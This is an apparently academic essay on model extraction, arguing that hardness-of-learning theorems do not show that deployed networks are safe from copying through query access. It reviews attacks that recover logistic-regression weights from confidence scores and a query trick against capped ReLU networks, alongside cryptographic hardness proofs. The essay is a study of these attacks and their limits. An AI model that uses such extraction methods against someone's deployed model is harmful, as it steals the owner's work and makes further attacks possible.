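# Why worst-case hardness of learning fails to protect trained models from extraction

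## Extraction, hardness theorems and the argument that joins them

Model extraction means building a copy of a machine-learning model, or of its behaviour, from its answers to queries. The model usually runs on its owner's servers, and customers send inputs and receive outputs over the internet without seeing the parameters (the numbers that training adjusted). Owners have a commercial reason to keep the parameters private, because training the model and assembling its data are expensive. They also have a security reason, because someone with a copy of a spam filter can test messages against it in private until one passes.

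Computational learning theory, a branch of theoretical computer science that took shape in the 1980s, studies nearly the same task in the abstract. An algorithm sees inputs and outputs of an unknown function and has to reproduce the function. Some of the field's best-known theorems show that learning can be hard. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, for example, no efficient algorithm can learn certain classes of neural network, even if it chooses its own inputs. A reader could easily infer from such results that a network behind an interface is safe from copying. That inference has several parts, and checking them requires some definitions.

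### What an attacker sees

An attacker with query access can choose inputs and see the model's outputs, which include generated text as well as predictions under the US government's definition (NIST glossary, *query access*). How much each output reveals depends on the interface. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports that the commercial prediction services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence values along with the predicted label at the time.

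Those extra numbers reveal nearly everything about a simple model. Logistic regression, a classifier with one weight per input feature, reports the confidence p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where x is the input, w the list of weights and β a constant. Rearranging gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknowns w and β. With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 random queries almost always determine them. Tramèr and colleagues ran attacks of this kind on models they had trained in their own Amazon accounts, and obtained a fully matching copy of a digit classifier with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

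If the owner withholds the scores, the attacker sees only the chosen class, which is called hard-label access. Tramèr and colleagues still matched several kinds of model on more than 99% of the input space, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries. For a model with two classes, hard-label access is what learning theorists call membership queries, in which the learner picks x and is told whether f(x) is 0 or 1. Other attacks assume access to the logits, the real-valued scores a model computes before it turns them into probabilities or a label.

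Most of the networks discussed here are ReLU networks. A unit with inputs x, weights w and a constant b, called the bias, outputs max(0, w·x + b), which is the weighted sum of its inputs plus the bias if that result is positive and zero otherwise. Units that work side by side form a layer, and each layer feeds the next until a last linear step produces the logits. The number of units in a layer is its width, and the number of layers is the network's depth. Since a unit either outputs zero or passes its sum through unchanged, the network computes a linear function on any region of input space where no unit switches between the two. The network's function therefore consists of linear pieces that meet along creases. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) points out that even a two-layer network can have exponentially many pieces.

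### What counts as a copy

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, order the possible goals by difficulty, and their list begins with one that nobody can reach. Exact extraction would recover the owner's architecture and every weight. For a ReLU network no number of queries is enough, because many different settings of the weights compute the same function. Take a unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight v. For any c > 0 we have max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z), and so

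v · max(0, w·x + b) = (v/c) · max(0, cw·x + cb).

Queries can at best identify a family of equivalent networks, not which member of it the owner stores. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves every output of the network unchanged. So does reordering the units within a layer, and ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Adding a dead unit, which never contributes to the output, also leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

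Functionally equivalent extraction requires recovering any one member of that family. The copy must give the same output as the target on every possible input, including inputs that no customer would send. Fidelity is a weaker requirement. It measures how often the copy agrees with the target, mistakes included, on inputs from a stated distribution. Task accuracy measures how often the copy gives the right answer, whether or not the target does.

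Jagielski and Papernot illustrate the difference with a target classifier that separates two kinds of points in the plane by a straight line, leaving four points on the wrong side. One copy has a slightly tilted line, but no point falls between the old line and the new, so it gives the same answer as the target on every point, including the four errors. A second copy has a line that puts all the points on the correct side. If there were 100 points, the first copy would score 100% on fidelity and 96% on task accuracy, and the second would score 96% on fidelity and 100% on task accuracy. Neither is functionally equivalent to the target, since each gives a different answer somewhere in the plane.

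Which copy is better depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who only wants to stop paying for the service will prefer the corrected copy, while one preparing a further attack, such as a search for inputs that fool the target, needs the target's own mistakes and will prefer the tilted copy. How well a copy scores also depends on the distribution of test inputs. Tramèr and colleagues measured disagreement both on test data that resembled the training data and on inputs spread uniformly over the whole input space, and a copy that does well on one may not do well on the other. Jagielski and colleagues note that fidelity on natural data is much easier to reach than functional equivalence, because natural data tend to occupy a small part of the input space.

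### What a hardness theorem quantifies over

Learning theory has its own definition of success. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the standard form, which goes back to a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant. There is a class C of possible target functions, whose description the learner has, and an unknown target f in C. Inputs follow some distribution D. The learner receives data about f, computes for a while and outputs a hypothesis h, i.e. a program meant to predict f. It succeeds if

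Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x from D,

and it must do so with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε and δ can be as small as one likes. An algorithm learns the class if it succeeds for every f in C and every D. It is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the length of the input, the size of the target, 1/ε and 1/δ. The error here is disagreement with the target, so it is simply one minus fidelity on D.

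For example, suppose C contains all conjunctions over 100 yes/no variables, which are rules such as "x₁ and not x₇ and x₂₀". The learner starts with the conjunction of every variable and its negation, 200 conditions in all. For each input labeled "yes", it removes the conditions that the input violates, and the remaining conditions form its hypothesis. For any method that fits its data with a rule from a finite class C, (1/ε)(ln|C| + ln(1/δ)) random examples are enough. There are 3¹⁰⁰ conjunctions, so with ε = δ = 0.01 the bound is about 11,450 examples, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs.

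Because of the logarithm in that bound, even the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers more or less anything a computer can evaluate quickly, needs only polynomially many examples. Those examples are enough to determine the function approximately, but there may be no fast way to find a function that fits them. The hardness therefore lies in computing time. Proofs of it for classes like this one rest on unproven assumptions because, as Servedio explains, an efficient learner would exist for any reasonable class if P = NP, i.e. if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve.

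A hardness theorem for a class C shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every function in C. Each efficient algorithm must fail on at least one function, but different algorithms may fail on different functions, and most functions in C may be easy to learn. This kind of hardness can't hold for a single fixed function, because an algorithm that prints that function succeeds immediately.

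A hardness theorem is stronger if it holds under a simple fixed distribution, such as the uniform one, than if D is arbitrary, because a proof for arbitrary D may put all the probability on a few awkward inputs. The running times of known learning algorithms can also differ widely between the two cases. For DNF formulas, which are ORs of polynomially many ANDs, Servedio reports an algorithm that takes time n^O(log(n/ε)) under the uniform distribution, where n is the number of variables. For arbitrary distributions, the best algorithm in the survey takes roughly 2^(n^(1/3)), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

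The learner's type of access makes a comparable difference. Random examples are input-output pairs whose inputs are drawn from D, while a learner with queries chooses the inputs itself. For learning a function of 1,000 bits that depends on only k of them from random examples under an arbitrary distribution, Servedio lists nothing faster than trying the roughly 1,000^k possible sets of bits. A learner with queries can start with two inputs that give different outputs, change half of the differing bits in the first to match the second, and query the result. The new output must differ from at least one of the original two, so a relevant bit lies among those that separate the new input from that original. Each query therefore halves the number of candidates, and about ten queries isolate one relevant bit. For n input bits, this method makes the total time polynomial in n and 2^k. A theorem that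 rules out learning from random examples therefore leaves open what an attacker with queries can do.

The theorems also differ in how much error they permit. Most rule out learning a hypothesis with small error ε, and some rule out even weak learning, meaning accuracy slightly better than a coin toss.

Some hardness results apply only when the learner must answer in a prescribed form, and someone copying a model has little reason to care about the form of the copy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) separates these results from hardness for learners that may output any efficient program. Hardness that depends on the form can vanish when the restriction is lifted. For example, under a standard assumption close to P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can learn DNF formulas with three terms if it must answer with another such formula, but the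 class becomes learnable in polynomial time if the algorithm may answer with an AND of three-way ORs.

### Worst-case and average-case hardness

A problem has worst-case hardness if no efficient algorithm solves every instance, even if nearly all instances are easy. It has average-case hardness if no efficient algorithm solves most instances drawn from a stated distribution. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) explain in *Average-Case Complexity* that cryptography needs a strong form of average-case hardness. Keys are generated at random, and a cipher fails if an attacker can read most users' messages, however hard the remaining keys are to break. A long expected running time is not enough either, because an attack that takes centuries on a third of the keys and seconds on the rest has a long average time but still breaks most keys. The modern definition of a one-way function, on which cryptography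 depends, therefore requires that every efficient algorithm fail to invert the function on all but a negligible share of random inputs.

In 1978, Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on the knapsack or subset-sum problem, which is to find which numbers in a given list of whole numbers add up to a given total. The problem is NP-complete, meaning that an efficient method for all its instances would yield one for every problem in NP. As Odlyzko describes the scheme in *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems*, the receiver publishes a list of n numbers. A sender with an n-bit message adds up the numbers at the positions where the bit is 1 and transmits the sum. An eavesdropper apparently has to solve a subset-sum problem to read the message.

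The receiver would face the same problem if the list had no hidden structure. The receiver therefore starts from an easy list, in which each number exceeds the sum of all earlier ones, say (2, 3, 7, 14). Given a total from such a list, the receiver can find which numbers were added by working down from the largest. To disguise the list, the receiver multiplies each entry by a secret number, say 10, and keeps the remainder after division by a secret modulus, say 31. The public list is then (20, 30, 8, 16), and the message 1011 becomes 20 + 8 + 16 = 44. To decode it, the receiver multiplies 44 by 28, which reverses multiplication by 10 modulo 31. The remainder after division by 31 is 23 = 14 + 7 + 2, which gives 1011 again.

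Adi Shamir announced an attack in the spring of 1982. Write U for the reversing multiplier (28 here), M for the modulus, a for a public number and b for the easy number behind it. Then b = aU − kM for some whole number k, and dividing by aM gives

U/M − k/a = b/(aM).

In real keys the smallest easy numbers are tiny compared with M, so for those entries the fractions k/a are extremely close to the secret ratio U/M and to each other. This is so unusual that it nearly always determines the values of k. Shamir saw that Hendrik Lenstra's algorithm for integer problems with a fixed number of variables could find these values in polynomial time. The attacker does not need the receiver's secrets, since any multiplier and modulus whose ratio is close enough to U/M will work. In the toy example, the multiplier 37 with modulus 41 turns the public list into (2, 3, 9, 18), another easy list, and turns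 44 into 29 = 18 + 9 + 2, or 1011.

*Integer Programming and Cryptography*, by Lenstra, explains that Shamir broke the knapsack cipher without solving the general knapsack problem, although *Scientific American* reported that he had solved it. His method solved almost all of the instances that the cipher's key generator produces, and the share it missed shrank rapidly as n grew. That was enough to break the cipher because, as Lenstra quotes Shamir, "a cryptosystem becomes useless when most of its keys can be efficiently cryptanalyzed". Odlyzko adds that other attacks later solved many knapsacks with no hidden structure, provided the numbers in them were large. In 1979, before he broke the cipher, Shamir had called for a "less worst-case oriented" complexity theory for judging such systems in *On the Cryptocomplexity of Knapsack Systems*.

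Researchers have proved that random instances of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as the worst instances of a related problem. No such link was known for NP-complete problems when Bogdanov and Trevisan wrote, and they describe results that, under standard conjectures, rule out a common type of proof that such a link exists.

The terms "worst-case" and "average-case" also apply to learning, with a member of the class in place of an instance. Average-case hardness of learning means that no efficient algorithm succeeds on most members from a stated distribution over the class. A theorem can assume average-case hardness and still have a worst-case conclusion. According to Blanc and colleagues, earlier hardness results for learners with a free choice of hypothesis all relied on cryptographic or other average-case assumptions. One such assumption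 is that pseudorandom functions exist. These are efficiently computable functions with a secret key, which no efficient observer without the key can tell from random ones. If a large class of networks contains a pseudorandom family, the class as a whole is hard to learn in the worst case, even if that family makes up a vanishing share of it.

### The argument in four premises

With these definitions, the argument that a deployed model is safe from extraction because learning is hard looks like this:

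1. There are networks that no efficient algorithm can learn from queries.
2. The deployed model is like those networks.
3. A useful copy requires learning in the theorem's sense.
4. The attacker has no more than the theorem's learner.

Therefore no efficient attacker can make a useful copy of the deployed model, and the model is safe.

Premise 1 is a mathematical result about classes of networks. Premise 2 applies that result to the particular network that training produced. Premise 3 defines the attacker's goal by the theorem's distribution and permitted error, and premise 4 limits the attacker's resources to a description of the class, the stated kind of access and polynomial time. The conclusion needs all four premises, and this section discusses them in order, starting with the proofs behind premise 1.

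## How hardness proofs construct networks that cannot be learned

Premise 1, that no efficient algorithm can learn certain networks from queries, is true if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. The proof constructs such networks explicitly. Two simpler constructions show how a network's weights can hide something from an attacker, though neither is enough to prove the premise.

### A network that is zero almost everywhere

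Jagielski and colleagues construct a small network that outputs zero except inside a box. Suppose each of the input's features can take p values between 0 and 1. An image with 8-bit pixels, for example, has p = 256. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into p equal intervals, with one possible value at the center of each, and pick an interval from a to b. Three ReLU units make a tent over it:

t(x) = (2/(b − a)) · [max(0, x − a) − 2·max(0, x − (a + b)/2) + max(0, x − b)].

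All three terms are zero to the left of a, and the first term rises from a onward. At the midpoint, the second term, which has double weight, turns the rise into an equally steep fall, and at b the third term levels the function off at zero. The factor in front gives the tent a height of 1. The paper prints half that factor, which would make the tents peak at 1/2, too low for the next step.

Now choose k features, pick an interval for each, and combine the tents:

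f(x) = max(0, t₁(x₁) + … + t_k(x_k) − (k − 1)).

No tent is higher than 1, so the sum can exceed k − 1 only if all k tents are above zero. The output is therefore zero unless all k features lie in their chosen intervals. The network has depth 2 and width 3k. There are p^k possible boxes, and no two overlap.

Suppose an attacker knows all of this except which box the owner picked. A query inside that box reveals it, but any other query returns zero and rules out only one box, so in the worst case the attacker needs about p^k queries. With p = 256 and k = 10, the hidden layer has only 30 units, but there are 256¹⁰ = 2⁸⁰ boxes, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. Trying them all at a billion queries per second would take nearly 40 million years. Because the argument only counts queries, it needs no unproven assumption and holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power.

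However, the theorem only shows that functionally equivalent extraction, a perfect copy, is out of reach. A program that always outputs zero agrees with this network on all but one in 2⁸⁰ of the possible inputs. The class is also easy to learn in Valiant's sense, under any distribution D. If D puts probability of more than ε on the box, then (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) random examples (461 for ε = δ = 0.01) will include a point inside it with probability at least 1 − δ, and the learner can identify the box from that point. If D puts probability of ε or less on the box, the zero program is good enough, because its error is at most ε.

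### A subset-sum problem in the weights

The second theorem of Jagielski and colleagues states that deciding whether two networks compute the same function, given the weights of both, is NP-hard in general. The proof encodes a subset-sum problem, the kind used in the knapsack cipher, in the weights of one network.

Take a list v of whole numbers and a target T. The inputs are bit strings, and v·x is the sum of the numbers that an input x selects. Three hidden units, each with v as its incoming weights, make a narrow tent around the target:

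g(x) = max(0, v·x − (T − ½)) − 2·max(0, v·x − T) + max(0, v·x − (T + ½)).

Since v·x is a whole number, g(x) is ½ if the selected numbers add up to T and zero otherwise. The other network always outputs zero. The two networks compute the same function exactly when no subset adds up to T, so a fast equivalence test would quickly solve every subset-sum problem.

With the toy list (20, 30, 8, 16) and T = 44, the network outputs ½ on the input 1011 and zero on the other fifteen inputs. If T is 45, it outputs zero everywhere, because even numbers cannot add up to 45. Anyone can check this by hand for four numbers, but for hundreds of very long ones, no known efficient method can always determine whether the network outputs zero everywhere, even when every weight is visible.

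The theorem makes it harder for an attacker to certify a finished copy, but not to produce one. In every hard instance, only a tiny share of inputs can hit the target, since otherwise random guessing would soon find one. The zero network is therefore again an almost perfect copy. The hardness is also only worst-case, as it was for the knapsack cipher. From their two theorems, Jagielski and colleagues conclude only that any efficient attack that guarantees functional equivalence has to make assumptions about the target network that exclude such cases.

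### Why a learner would break a pseudorandom function

Premise 1 requires a network that every efficient learner gets wrong on a large share of inputs. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, construct one from a pseudorandom function. They prove that if either of two standard cryptographic assumptions holds, no efficient algorithm can learn all polynomial-size ReLU networks of a certain constant depth to within an average squared error of 1/16, on inputs whose coordinates are drawn independently from a Gaussian centered at zero. This holds even if the learner can query any real-valued input, sees the exact output, and can produce a copy of any form. A program that always outputs ½ already has an error of at most 1/4 on the networks in the proof.

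The core of the argument is as old as Valiant's 1984 paper. Let f_s be a pseudorandom function that turns d bits into one bit, with a secret key s. Suppose that an efficient learner could query f_s and produce a copy that is right on 75% of inputs. Now give someone a sealed device that computes either f_s, for a random key, or a truly random function. They can find out which as follows:

1. Run the learner, and pass each of its queries to the device.
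2. When the learner has produced its copy, draw 1,000 new inputs at random.
3. Count how often the copy's prediction matches the device's output.

If the device computes f_s, about 750 predictions will match. If it computes a random function, its outputs on new inputs are random bits independent of everything the learner saw, so about 500 predictions will match, give or take 16. The inputs are almost certainly new, because with d = 128 and a trillion queries, the chance that a random input is one the learner has already tried is about 1 in 2⁸⁸. The learner would therefore give an efficient way to tell f_s from a random function, and by definition none exists.

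The same test detects a copy that is right only slightly more than half the time, if the tester draws more inputs. Queries don't help the learner, since the tester can pass on any query the learner makes. The learner fails for a random key, so learning is hard on average within this family.

An earlier theorem shows why this tool is needed against an attacker who can make queries. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, start from a local pseudorandom generator, which stretches a secret seed of n bits into many more bits that look random. Each output bit depends on only k bits of the seed, where k stays fixed as n grows, and the positions of those k bits are random but public. The learner gets these positions as input and the output bit as the label. For any seed, a small network computes the label from the positions. An efficient learner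 could train on some output bits and predict the rest, which would be impossible if they were truly random.

In this way Daniely and Vardi prove that depth-3 ReLU networks are hard to learn from random examples with Gaussian inputs. An attacker with queries, however, could choose the positions. The attacker could fix k − 1 of them so that the last one affects the output, then move the last one through the rest of the seed. Comparing the outputs shows which of these seed bits are equal, so roughly n queries reveal the whole seed, up to swapping 0s and 1s. A pseudorandom function, by contrast, must by definition withstand chosen inputs.

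### From a circuit to a network

The proof also needs a ReLU network that computes f_s. Cryptographers have designed pseudorandom functions for very shallow circuits made of AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least m of its inputs are 1. If S is the number of inputs that are 1, two ReLU units do the job:

max(0, S − m + 1) − max(0, S − m).

Both terms are zero when S ≤ m − 1, and they differ by 1 when S ≥ m. An OR gate is a threshold gate with m = 1, an AND gate is one with m equal to the number of inputs, and NOT is 1 − x. A circuit with L layers of gates therefore becomes a network with L hidden layers, and the key determines its weights.

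This network is as secure as the pseudorandom function when its inputs are bit strings, but an attacker can also send other values. If an input is 0.5, some gates receive fractional sums and produce fractional outputs that depend on how the gates connect. An attacker might work out the wiring, and then the key, by slightly changing one coordinate and measuring how much the output changes. The assumption that f_s is pseudorandom gives no protection against this attack, because it covers only the outputs on bit strings.

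### The lift to real-valued inputs

Chen and colleagues close this gap with a technique from Daniely and Vardi, who developed it for random examples. The idea is to round every input to bits before it reaches f. Let sign(t) be 1 for positive t and 0 otherwise, and apply it to each coordinate of the real input z. If the network computed f(sign z), an attacker would learn nothing from real inputs. But the sign function jumps at zero, and a ReLU network can't jump. The best it can do is a steep ramp,

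r(t) = [max(0, t + δ) − max(0, t − δ)]/(2δ),

which is 0 below −δ, 1 above δ, and climbs in a straight line between them. On the ramp, fractional values still get through to f.

So the construction adds an alarm. Each coordinate contributes 1 to a quantity called bad(z) if it lies within δ of zero and nothing if it is at least 2δ away, with a straight slope in between. The lifted network computes

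F(z) = max(0, f(r(z)) − bad(z)).

For example, if δ = 0.01 and z = (0.7, −1.2, 0.005), the last coordinate is on the ramp, so f receives (1, 0, 0.75), and its output could reveal something about the wiring. But bad(z) is 1, and f never exceeds 1 because a final gate of the kind above stays between 0 and 1 for any real input. F(z) is therefore zero whatever f outputs. If the last coordinate is 0.015 instead, the rounding works properly and f receives the bits 101. Then bad(z) is ½, and F(z) is ½ if f(101) = 1 and zero if f(101) = 0.

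In every case, F(z) equals max(0, f(sign z) − bad(z)). The proof relies on this formula because it lets anyone who can query f on bit strings compute F at any real point. They round z to sign z, query f once, subtract bad(z), which involves no secret, and replace a negative result with zero. A real-valued query to the network therefore reveals no more than one ordinary query to the pseudorandom function.

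In two dimensions, the axes cut the plane into four quadrants. Over each quadrant, the function is either zero everywhere or a plateau of height 1 that slopes down to zero near the axes. The plateaus all have the same shape, and the key determines only which quadrants have one. With 128 coordinates there are 2¹²⁸ such regions, and knowing which of the regions visited so far have plateaus doesn't help predict whether the next one does.

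If weights could be arbitrarily large, a steep enough ramp would make the alarm unnecessary for random examples, because they would almost never land on the ramp. But an attacker who can query the network can aim queries at the ramp, however steep it is.

The last step is to show that a copy of F that is accurate on Gaussian inputs would predict f. The signs of a Gaussian input are uniformly random bits. With 128 coordinates and δ = 0.0001, about 2% of inputs have some coordinate within 2δ of zero, and on the rest F(z) is exactly f(sign z). A predictor for f can therefore take a bit string, draw a random size for each coordinate, attach the signs that the bits prescribe, run the copy on the result and round its output to 0 or 1. Where F(z) equals f(sign z), rounding gives the wrong bit only if the copy is off by at least ½, a squared error of at least 1/4. If the average squared error is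 1/16, this can happen on at most a quarter of inputs. The prediction is then right at least 73% of the time, well above the 50% that pseudorandomness allows.

The lift adds two layers, one to round the inputs and one for the final max. The shallowest pseudorandom functions from widely believed assumptions need four layers of gates, so the hard networks have six hidden layers. Three of the same researchers had already found an efficient algorithm that learns any ReLU network with one hidden layer from queries. Chen and colleagues left the depths in between open. They expected a full answer to be difficult because it seems tied to an old open question in circuit complexity about how shallow a circuit can be and still compute a pseudorandom function.

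### Two unproved assumptions

The version with six hidden layers relies on the decisional Diffie-Hellman (DDH) assumption, which concerns powers of a fixed element g in a suitable group, such as the powers of a suitable number modulo a large prime. Someone picks secret exponents a and b and publishes g^a and g^b. Under DDH, no efficient algorithm can then tell g^(ab) from g^c, where c is a random exponent.

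The alternative is Learning with Errors, or LWE. The secret is a list w of n numbers modulo q. Each sample consists of a random list x and the value w·x + e modulo q, where e is a small random error. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell such samples from pairs whose second entry is random. This would be false without the errors, because solving a system of linear equations would reveal w after little more than n samples. With suitable parameters, LWE is as hard as the worst instances of certain lattice problems. LWE also yields hard networks of constant depth, but Chen and colleagues do not work out the constant.

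Nobody has proved either assumption, and nobody knows how to derive a theorem like this one from P ≠ NP alone. Daniely and Vardi attribute this to the learner's freedom to output any program, which makes it very difficult to turn an NP-hard problem into a learning problem.

A hardness proof can avoid cryptographic assumptions by restricting the learner. Chen and colleagues also prove, unconditionally, that two-hidden-layer networks are hard for statistical-query algorithms, which see the data only through noisy averages. One of their proofs hides a parity function, which computes whether the number of 1s at certain secret positions is odd. They call the result "somewhat unconvincing" because another kind of algorithm learns these networks easily by discarding the uninformative samples, rounding the rest to bits and solving linear equations for the secret positions. They therefore give another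 proof using a function that seems hard for other algorithms too, but the reason to believe it is hard for them is again a cryptographic assumption.

The main evidence that DDH and LWE are hard is that capable people have tried to break them and failed, so new attacks matter. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers called CIRG, says that Anthropic found a quantum algorithm in 2026 that solves some structured variants of LWE in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n). The learning theorem needs only plain LWE, which has no such structure. Anthropic reported no better attack, classical or quantum, on unstructured lattices, and CIRG regards some of Anthropic's other findings as support for the security of these lattices.

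On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so it is unknown whether the findings affect DDH or LWE. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. Several of those standards use structured relatives of LWE, which is mildly reassuring about LWE itself. DDH belongs to the older cryptography that the standards are replacing. If DDH were broken, the theorem would still hold under LWE, but without a stated depth of six.

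### Secrets in place of training data

All three constructions use weights set by hand to encode the position of a box, a subset-sum problem or a key. Gradient descent and most other learning methods improve a guess in small steps, so they need nearby outputs that show whether a step went in the right direction. The outputs of these networks don't provide that information. Every query outside the box returns zero, however close it is to the box. A subset that misses the target by 1 produces the same zero as one that misses it by a million. In the lifted network, moving a coordinate across zero replaces the output with an apparently unrelated bit.

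Training on examples would not lead to such weights either. For the box and the subset-sum network, practically all randomly drawn examples would have the label zero, so training would produce the zero function. For the lifted network, the theorem rules out training because training is a learning algorithm, and one that could efficiently find this network from examples of its behavior would break the pseudorandom function. Whoever builds the network has to start from the key, much as an owner would when deliberately implementing a cipher as a network.

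A deployed model, by contrast, gets its weights from gradient descent on data with regularities, and it is useful because it captures enough of them. That doesn't prove that the model is easy to copy. Training starts from random weights that the attacker doesn't know and often uses private data, and none of these proofs rules out that the weights or data act like a key. But the proofs give no reason to think they do, and premise 2 depends on one. Random weights are the natural place to look for such a reason, because they contain a lot of unknown information that nobody chose to make learning hard.

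## Hardness results for random and perturbed weights

Premise 2, that the deployed model is like the networks in the hardness proofs, would be far more plausible if networks with ordinary random weights were hard to learn. An owner then wouldn't need to set a key by hand, and could argue that training is unlikely to end at one of the rare networks that are easy to learn.

Two theorems about random weights are compatible, despite their seemingly opposite conclusions, because they choose the weights and inputs in a different order. The first shows that most small random networks are hard to learn when the input distribution is chosen after the weights. The second, which both researchers behind the first also worked on, shows that most random networks of any fixed depth are learnable when the input distribution is chosen before the weights.

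In a worst-case theorem, the learning algorithm is fixed first, and an adversary then picks the weights that the algorithm handles worst. Valiant's definition lets the adversary pick the distribution of inputs as well. If the weights are random, the adversary no longer picks them but may still pick the input distribution. An adversary who sees the weights first has much more power, because it can choose the distribution based on them.

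### Weights first, inputs second

Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, let the adversary see the weights. Their networks have n inputs and about (log n)² hidden units, and compute

h(x) = min(1, max(0, w₁·x) + … + max(0, w_m·x)).

Daniely and Vardi prove that no efficient algorithm can learn networks with random weights in the following setting, if random K-SAT formulas are hard to refute. The weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution, from a uniform distribution on an interval around zero, or by coin flips between r and −r. An adversary sees the weights and chooses a distribution of inputs, from which the learner receives random examples. The learner must reach an average squared error of at most 1/10, with probability at least 3/4 over the weights and its own random choices.

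A K-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of K conditions to hold, such as "x₁ or not x₇ or x₂₀". With 100 variables and 1,000 random clauses of three conditions each, the expected number of assignments that satisfy every clause is about 10⁻²⁸, so there is almost certainly none. The assumption is that for any fixed d, if K is large enough, no efficient algorithm can tell random formulas with n variables and n^d clauses from satisfiable ones. Extra clauses make the task easier, and the best algorithms that Daniely and Vardi cite need about n^1.5 clauses for K = 3 and about n^(K/2) for larger K. Like the assumptions behind cryptography, this one concerns average-case hardness.

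The proof starts from networks whose secret weights are all +1 or −1, which are hard to learn under the same assumption, and disguises them as random networks. For example, suppose a hidden unit has secret weights (1, −1), and two draws from a normal distribution give 0.4 and 1.3. Multiplying the weights by these numbers gives (0.4, −1.3), and dividing the input (3, 2) by them gives (7.5, 1.54). The weighted sum is still 1, so the example keeps its label. Because the normal distribution is symmetric around zero, (0.4, −1.3) and (0.4, 1.3) are equally likely draws. The new weights therefore look like random weights, whatever the secret signs were.

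Someone who doesn't know the secret can apply this disguise, because it only requires dividing the inputs. An efficient learner for random networks would therefore learn the original networks too. The full proof replaces the two numbers with a random matrix, which makes the weights of all the hidden units random and independent.

Daniely and Vardi also show that, under the K-SAT assumption, no generic property of random weights is enough to make learning easy on every input distribution. Suppose at least 90% of random weight settings had some property, and an algorithm could learn every network with that property, on any input distribution, with probability at least 90%. The algorithm would then learn a random network with probability at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which exceeds the theorem's threshold of 3/4.

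This theorem comes closer than any other to supporting premise 2, but its hard inputs are unusual. The proof constructs them by dividing each input coordinate by the random number that scales its weight, and photographs and sentences aren't tailored to a model's random numbers in this way. The hard inputs don't have to be large, however. In a version for convolutional networks, where every hidden unit applies the same weights to its own patch of the input, a length of √n is enough when the weights are on a standard scale.

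An attacker who can query the network can also avoid the difficulty. The network has no biases, so multiplying an input by a positive number t multiplies the sum of the hidden units by t. If t is small enough, the sum stays below the cap at 1, and the attacker can divide the output by t to get the uncapped sum at the original input. This uncapped sum is a plain network with one hidden layer, which efficient query algorithms can learn.

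### Noise around a chosen network

Smoothed analysis is a compromise between worst-case and random weights. An adversary picks the network, small random noise shifts every weight and bias, and the algorithm must learn the shifted network with high probability. Its running time is allowed to grow at most polynomially as the noise shrinks.

There was reason to hope that noise would make learning easy, because noise destroys exact coincidences. In the subset-sum network, for instance, the three hidden units cancel each other when the sum differs from the target, but they no longer do so if each weight shifts a little. Efficient algorithms also already existed for depth-2 networks with Gaussian inputs and non-degenerate weights. A weight matrix is non-degenerate if its smallest singular value is not too close to zero. Roughly, this means that no unit's weights are almost a linear combination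 of the other units' weights. Even a little noise makes nearly every matrix non-degenerate.

Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, prove that if local pseudorandom generators exist, no efficient algorithm can learn all depth-3 ReLU networks from random Gaussian inputs, even after noise is added to the weights. Under that assumption, Gaussian inputs and non-degenerate weights together aren't enough to make learning efficient at depth 3.

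The hard network here computes one output bit of a generator from its secret seed, and the proof gives every important unit a margin that noise can't bridge. One kind of unit checks whether several conditions all hold. With three conditions, it receives

3 · (number of conditions that hold) − 7,

which is 2 if all three hold and at most −1 otherwise. The proof chooses the noise so small that it almost certainly changes no unit's input by more than ½ (for inputs of ordinary length). The unit then receives at least 1.5 or at most −0.5, so it still outputs either a clearly positive number or zero.

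The final unit starts from a bias of 1 and subtracts the outputs of all the checking units. Suppose noise has raised the bias to 1.1 and reduced the subtraction weight for one checking unit from 1 to 0.9. If that unit outputs 1.5, the final unit receives at most 1.1 − 0.9 × 1.5 = −0.25 and outputs zero. If all the checking units output zero, the final unit outputs its bias, 1.1. The noise leaves the secret bit just as easy to read from the output and the seed just as hard to learn from random examples.

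So each hard network has a neighborhood of hard networks around it, and a rounding error in the weights would not remove the hardness. But that neighborhood can still be a tiny part of the space of weights. If 1,000 weights can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and noise shifts each by at most 0.001, the neighborhood makes up a fraction 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ of the space, and a random draw would almost never land in it.

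The same paper has a second theorem, for depth 2, in which the inputs are noisy as well as the weights. Each input is a string of bits, most of them 1, with Gaussian noise added to every coordinate. Learning remains hard under the same assumption. Both theorems use a ReLU output unit, while the known efficient algorithms for depth 2 assume a linear output, so some cases in between are unsettled. Daniely and colleagues also asked what happens if the noise on the weights is much larger. Very large noise swamps the adversary's choice and leaves a random network, and they answered the question for that case the same year.

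### Inputs first, weights second

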